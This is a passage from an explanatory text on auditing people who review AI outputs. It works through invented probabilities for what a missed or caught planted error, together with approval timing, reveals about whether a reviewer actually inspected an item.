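| Evidence opened, error missed | The reviewer looked without taking it in | The reviewer could not interpret the evidence | Give similar evidence to comparable reviewers without the AI's answer |
| Evidence never opened, error caught | The error was visible in the output itself | The reviewer already knew the case | Plant errors in unfamiliar cases that only the evidence reveals |

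Even a reviewer who usually reads everything may approve one obvious error by accident, perhaps by pressing the wrong key or answering a phone call in the middle of the item. Accident is a poor explanation if the same reviewer approves five obvious errors within seconds.

### How much one miss should change an auditor's mind

Probability can show how strongly a miss counts against inspection. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a reviewer did or did not inspect an item containing an obvious planted error. Reviewers who inspect such an item catch the error 80% of the time. Those who don't inspect it reject it 5% of the time anyway, by luck. If the reviewer misses the error, then

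probability of inspection = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If reviewers inspected 100 of 200 such items, they would miss 20 errors in the inspected items and 95 in the others. Inspected items would therefore account for 17% of the 115 missed errors.

Now suppose the error is hard to spot, and reviewers who inspect the item catch it only 30% of the time. Reviewers would miss 70 errors in the inspected items and 95 in the others, so 70 of the 165 misses would follow an inspection. The auditor would learn very little from a miss, because the estimated chance that the reviewer inspected the item would fall only from 50% to 42%.

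| Chance that the reviewer inspected the item | Obvious error | Hard error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 50% | 50% |
| After a miss | 17% | 42% |
| After a catch | 94% | 86% |

Catching a hard error is good evidence that a reviewer inspected the item if reviewers who don't inspect rarely reject items, though missing one is not good evidence that the reviewer didn't inspect it. If those who don't inspect reject 20% of items instead of 5%, catching a hard error raises the chance of inspection only to 60%.

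How much a missed error reveals also depends on how often the reviewer usually inspects items. If their record suggests that they inspect 90% of items, one missed obvious error lowers the chance that they inspected that item to about 65%, so it would be unfair to treat the miss as proof of rubber-stamping.

To use real numbers, an auditor would have to estimate both catch rates. A comparison group that has to find the faults without an AI's answer, like the 14 students who worked without the aid, can show how often people catch faults when they try. The reviewer's false-rejection rate roughly estimates how often they would reject a faulty item without reading it.

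Approval times from the log can then refine the estimate. Suppose that 10% of the misses after an inspection are approvals within eight seconds, compared with 60% of the misses without one. Among the 115 missed obvious errors, that makes two fast approvals after an inspection and 57 without. If this reviewer approved the item within eight seconds, the chance that they inspected it falls from 17% to about 3%.

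The reviewer also scrolled very little and hardly moved the mouse, but the auditor should not lower the estimate again for that. Nobody can do much of either in eight seconds, so these traces add little to the timing evidence.
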